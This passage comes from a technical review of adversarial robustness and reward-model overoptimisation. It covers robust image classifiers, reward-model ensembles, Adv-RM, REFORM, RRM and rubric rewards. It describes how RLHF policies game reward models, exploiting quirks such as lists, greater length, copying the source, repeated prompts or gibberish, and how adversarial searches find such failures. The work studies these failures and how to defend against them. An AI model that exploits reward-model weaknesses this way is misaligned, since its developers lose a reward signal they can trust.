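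The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classified 93.6% of normal images correctly and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, the best of the four robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used in 2026 had 79.7% accuracy on normal images and 62.3% under attack at 4/255. Ordinary networks end up at zero accuracy under attack. These models do far better, but small changes still make them misclassify many images.

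Only two robust models were more accurate on normal images than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. We would expect this if adversarial training makes networks give up useful features. But adversarial training is also a harder task, so networks might lose accuracy because they lack capacity or data. In about half of the comparisons, the ordinary model had a related design, because nobody had published the accuracy of one with the same design. With exact matches only, the average loss in accuracy still ranged from 4 to 14 points.

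One of Bunzel's results fits the features account particularly well. Among CIFAR-10 models robust at 8/255, the one that came closest to the best ordinary accuracy combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one. The non-robust classifier presumably supplies information that the robust one has learned to ignore.

Averaging alone seems to give ordinary classifiers little protection, because the small perturbations that Crawford and colleagues computed on four standard networks also fooled a fifth.

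The prediction about superposition is harder to check. Among the four ImageNet classifiers, accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 42.2% for a network with 44.5 million parameters to about 60% for two with nearly 200 million. This fits the prediction, since larger networks have more room for their concepts. But all four were adversarially trained, with different recipes, and a larger network may simply be better at learning complicated robust features. A direct test would be to reduce the overlap between concepts in a full-sized network without adversarial training, then attack it again.

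### Images made by raising a class score

A policy trained on a reward model doesn't have to stay within ε of anything, so robustness to small changes might not help much there. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) came closer to the reward-model problem in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They raised a classifier's score for a chosen class as far as they could and looked at the resulting pictures.

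They gave a ResNet-50 adversarial training, then drew a rough starting image x₀ from a normal distribution fitted to real images of the chosen class y. From there they used PGD to find

$$x=\underset{\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L(x',y)$$

which is the nearby image that the classifier most confidently assigns to y. "Nearby" is generous here. For ImageNet the search could move an L2 distance of 40, although the training had used changes of at most 3. For CIFAR-10 the distances were 30 and 0.5. The optimiser could therefore go 13 and 60 times as far as anything the classifier had trained against.

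The results were varied, recognisable pictures of animals and objects. The same procedure raises an ordinary classifier's score through changes that look like noise, and earlier researchers had needed extra constraints to get recognisable pictures from such a classifier. The robust ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, well below an ordinary ResNet-50, yet its score was safer to maximise. This supports the claim that accuracy on fresh data is a poor guide to what happens when a model's score is maximised.

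The pictures were less realistic than one standard measure suggested. The Inception Score rates generated images by how confidently another network labels them and how varied the labels are. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. But they did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks. Although their content is recognisable, the pictures therefore make the scoring network more confident than their realism justifies.

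Another failure came from a robust cue. Santurkar and colleagues used adversarial training under an L∞ limit to train a classifier to distinguish only horses from zebras. The classifier apparently associated horses with blue sky, and raising its "horse" score on a picture of a zebra did not produce a plausible horse. Blue sky is a robust cue, like the water behind a waterbird, so this kind of training does not discourage its use, but it is still the wrong thing to maximise. Santurkar and colleagues expect richer datasets to help, because a classifier with more classes to separate has to learn more about the objects.

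Researchers disagree about why robust classifiers have this property. One view is that adversarial training teaches them more high-level features. *MAGIC* (2022) contrasts this with a conjecture that the training keeps a classifier's gradients closer to the set of natural images. If the conjecture is the whole explanation, a robust classifier's score may be no better than an ordinary one's at measuring whether an image shows a horse. Gradient steps would tend to stay among plausible images, but an optimiser that searched in another way might still find implausible images that score highly.

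Reznik and colleagues used such an optimiser to make their pictures on which robust classifiers disagree. The optimiser, which needs no gradients, tries batches of candidate settings for BigGAN, keeps what the best ones have in common and repeats. Eight runs for each combination of classifiers and classes produced nearly all the pictures they wanted. On each picture, at least one robust classifier gave a high score that was a poor guide to the content. This search, like Nakkiran's attack, favours errors that models don't share, so we learn little from it about the errors they do share. Reznik and colleagues also describe earlier work that changed pixels directly until robust classifiers disagreed, but people often could not recognise the resulting pictures.

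Style transfer, another kind of optimisation, gives evidence that robustness itself matters, rather than some other effect of adversarial training. It alters a photograph until a network's internal responses resemble its responses to a painting. It fails with ordinary ResNets but works with robust ones, and also with VGG, an older design, without adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small change to an image could move each layer's output, relative to the typical distance between the outputs for two different images. VGG's early layers were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. When the researchers used one layer at a time for style transfer, the more robust layers gave better results. The comparison covers only a few networks, but it suggests that the results depend on the robustness of the particular features the optimiser acts on.

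Robust scores also help when something else keeps the search among plausible images. In guided diffusion, a generator turns noise into an image step by step while a classifier's gradient steers it towards a class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one. The generator restrains the search much as the starting policy does under a KL penalty, so the result suggests that a better score and such a restraint can complement each other.

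### Averaging reward models

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran the averaging test on reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising forum posts, giving helpful answers, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

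The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on fresh comparisons. For forum summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They agreed much less about the responses that optimisation selected. When two models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. Some disagreement is natural among responses of similar quality, but models from other pretraining runs also gave the selected responses clearly lower scores than the model that had picked them, which suggests errors peculiar to that model.

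Ensembles of five reward models reduced these errors. On forum summaries, responses chosen by the ensemble's average score beat the starting policy's responses 90% of the time when the members came from different pretraining runs, compared with 87.3% when they shared one and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some errors. A separate language-model judge also preferred the ensembles, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning.

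In these tests, Eisenstein and colleagues ran new optimisation against the ensemble, using its score to select responses and train policies. During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single models. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers that contained lists rose to about 50% under three of the five members and under the ensemble itself. Forum summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. People had slightly preferred both longer summaries and copying, so these two cues fit the account based on shared predictive features.

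Lists were not a useful feature in these data: about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected answers contained one, so lists did not predict preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way to answers unlike their training data. Lists could also accompany something else that the models had learned to value. In either case, if averaging the models' scores does not remove an error, the models share that error, but it does not necessarily come from a useful feature.

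The factual summaries failed for another reason. They became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. The reward models may have judged factual agreement correctly. If so, the problem was that the summaries were rewarded for nothing else, and no ensemble could correct that.

The two-measurement example shows what averaging can and cannot do. Suppose each reward model's score is x₁ + 40x₂ + 40z, where x₁ is quality, x₂ is style and each model has its own meaningless z. A KL-penalised policy raises each measurement in proportion to its weight and variance, so the sources of the increase in score are:

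| Score that the policy maximises | Quality, x₁ | Style, x₂ | Quirks, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| Average of five | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| Average of very many | 20% | 80% | 0% |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that the true reward would produce, provided the members' errors cancel on average. If the members share a bias, the policy instead approaches the best one for the biased average.

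An ensemble can also penalise responses on which its members disagree, but disagreement doesn't reliably indicate a bad response. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* compared the disagreement between two reward models with the score from a much larger "gold" one. The correlation was −0.05 on the starting policy's responses, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting their quality. It was −0.70 on responses from an adversarial search. A penalty for disagreement should work against bizarre adversarial text but mostly add noise to ordinary training.

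### Training on failures that a search finds

The researchers also used Adv-RM, the attack from the same paper, to produce training data. They added the responses it found to the training comparisons as rejected responses, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded.

That result comes from a fresh run of the same kind of search. A more independent test was to train new policies on the hardened reward models. These policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with a gold reward model, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main gain was stability. The whole procedure used three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

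The hardened model lost no accuracy overall, scoring 84.0% on RewardBench compared with 83.3% after ordinary training. If Adv-RM had removed predictive cues, we would expect some loss, as happens with image classifiers. The failures also look like quirks of individual models. One leading reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and a third to responses without punctuation. Attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron reward models.

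However, a search for disagreement was bound to favour quirks, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss errors that all the reward models share. Adv-RM's attacks also differ from the results of ordinary overoptimisation. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of Adv-RM's attacks on three leading reward models, but only 18% to 24% of the attacks produced by training policies for three times the usual number of steps. Many of the responses from this longer training were good, with minor faults such as too much formatting.

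Training on Adv-RM's strange examples made ordinary RLHF more stable, either because quirks do matter in ordinary training or because the examples made the reward model score unusual text lower in general. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Using many more than 1,000 examples made the policies worse, which the paper attributes to a lack of variety among the examples.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* describes a search called REFORM that needs no second reward model. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, REFORM uses a policy trained on people's preferences and, at each step, picks one of the policy's most likely tokens that keeps the reward low. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, it does the same with a policy trained on reversed preferences, but picks tokens that keep the reward high. REFORM runs this search only on the 5% of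 training pairs that the reward model fits best. It then adds the failures, correctly ranked, to the training data and trains a new reward model.

On one dataset this increased the number of pairs by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790, presumably because each selected pair can yield a variant of both responses. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on that dataset, and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test set has 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs, too few to show a real loss of accuracy.

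The main test of robustness used four fixed kinds of rewrite: padding, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words and putting them in capitals. On average, REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, except when harmful words were in capitals. The rewrites did not come from REFORM's own search, so the improvement carried over to failures other than those it had found. However, no optimiser had adapted the rewrites to the new models.

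The paper also used the retrained reward model to choose the best of 16 responses and to train policies. A language-model judge rated the results about as harmless as before or slightly better. Both uses optimised against the retrained model, but they did not test it severely because the reinforcement-learning runs stopped early. Repeating the search against the retrained model, as Adv-RM did, would show whether REFORM had removed the weakness or only some examples of it.

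### Pairs in which style does not predict the winner

If a reward model has learned a cue that really predicts preference, the most direct remedy is to change the data so that the cue stops predicting it. Developers can write pairs of responses that differ only in an irrelevant cue, such as length, and label them as ties. In the two-measurement example, each such pair has the same x₁ but different values of x₂, so any weight on x₂ increases the loss. With enough of these pairs, the score depends only on x₁.

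Success would then make the reward model less accurate on natural pairs, because it could no longer use style to identify the careful writer. A developer who chose reward models by their accuracy on fresh comparisons would reject the better target. The features account predicts this loss of accuracy, but the account based on quirks does not.

The closest evidence comes from RRM, a method that compares a response to one prompt with random responses written for other prompts. The relevant response should win whatever its length or formatting, so over many such pairs style stops predicting the winner. These pairs differ in much more than one cue, so they are a rough version of the remedy. They also increased the dataset from 42,537 pairs to 340,296 in REFORM's comparison.

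In the Adv-RM study's fresh RLHF runs, RRM was a strong competitor to Adv-RM, though training with it was less stable. On REFORM's fixed rewrites, RRM was less robust on average than REFORM. Both comparisons come from papers that propose a rival method, and neither measures how much RRM reduces the weight given to any particular cue. Removing a cue by selecting data can also be difficult, as Singhal and colleagues found with length on one of their datasets.

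### Checking a response one criterion at a time

Another approach is to give the learned judge less to decide. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, 2026) studied questions about images, where a program can check some parts of an answer but not others. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the reference. For other criteria, a language model judges the response against a reference text.

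The model that copies values from the response never receives the correct answer, since it might otherwise report that answer when the response doesn't contain it. Neither model receives the image, because either could then work out the answer itself. Failing an essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, so a policy cannot make up for a wrong answer by doing well on other criteria.

Yu and colleagues tested these rubric rewards against a new optimiser with little to restrain it, training a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with no KL penalty. Average accuracy on 15 public benchmarks rose from 73.5% to between 77.7% and 78.2%, depending on the training data, compared with between 76.4% and 77.4% for a reward that only checked the final answer. Accuracy also held up for longer in training with rubrics, whereas with the simpler reward it often levelled off or fell.

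These runs compare rubrics with a simpler program-checked reward, not with an ordinary reward model, so they don't measure how much overoptimisation the precautions prevented. Yu and colleagues also reported only each method's best saved version, chosen by its average on the same 15 benchmarks, which hides any later decline.

The researchers tested the precautions directly on a fixed set of responses, including 250 written to exploit weaknesses in the scoring model. With the precautions in place, the scoring model gave undeserved credit to 18.0% of these adversarial responses. The rate was 21.2% without the program's check, and 22.4% when the model could see the image and the reference answers. Accuracy on normal responses stayed close to 95% in every version, so it barely reflected these differences. The remaining 18% matters more in training than in a fixed test, because a policy that finds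 one response that earns undeserved credit will learn to produce more like it.
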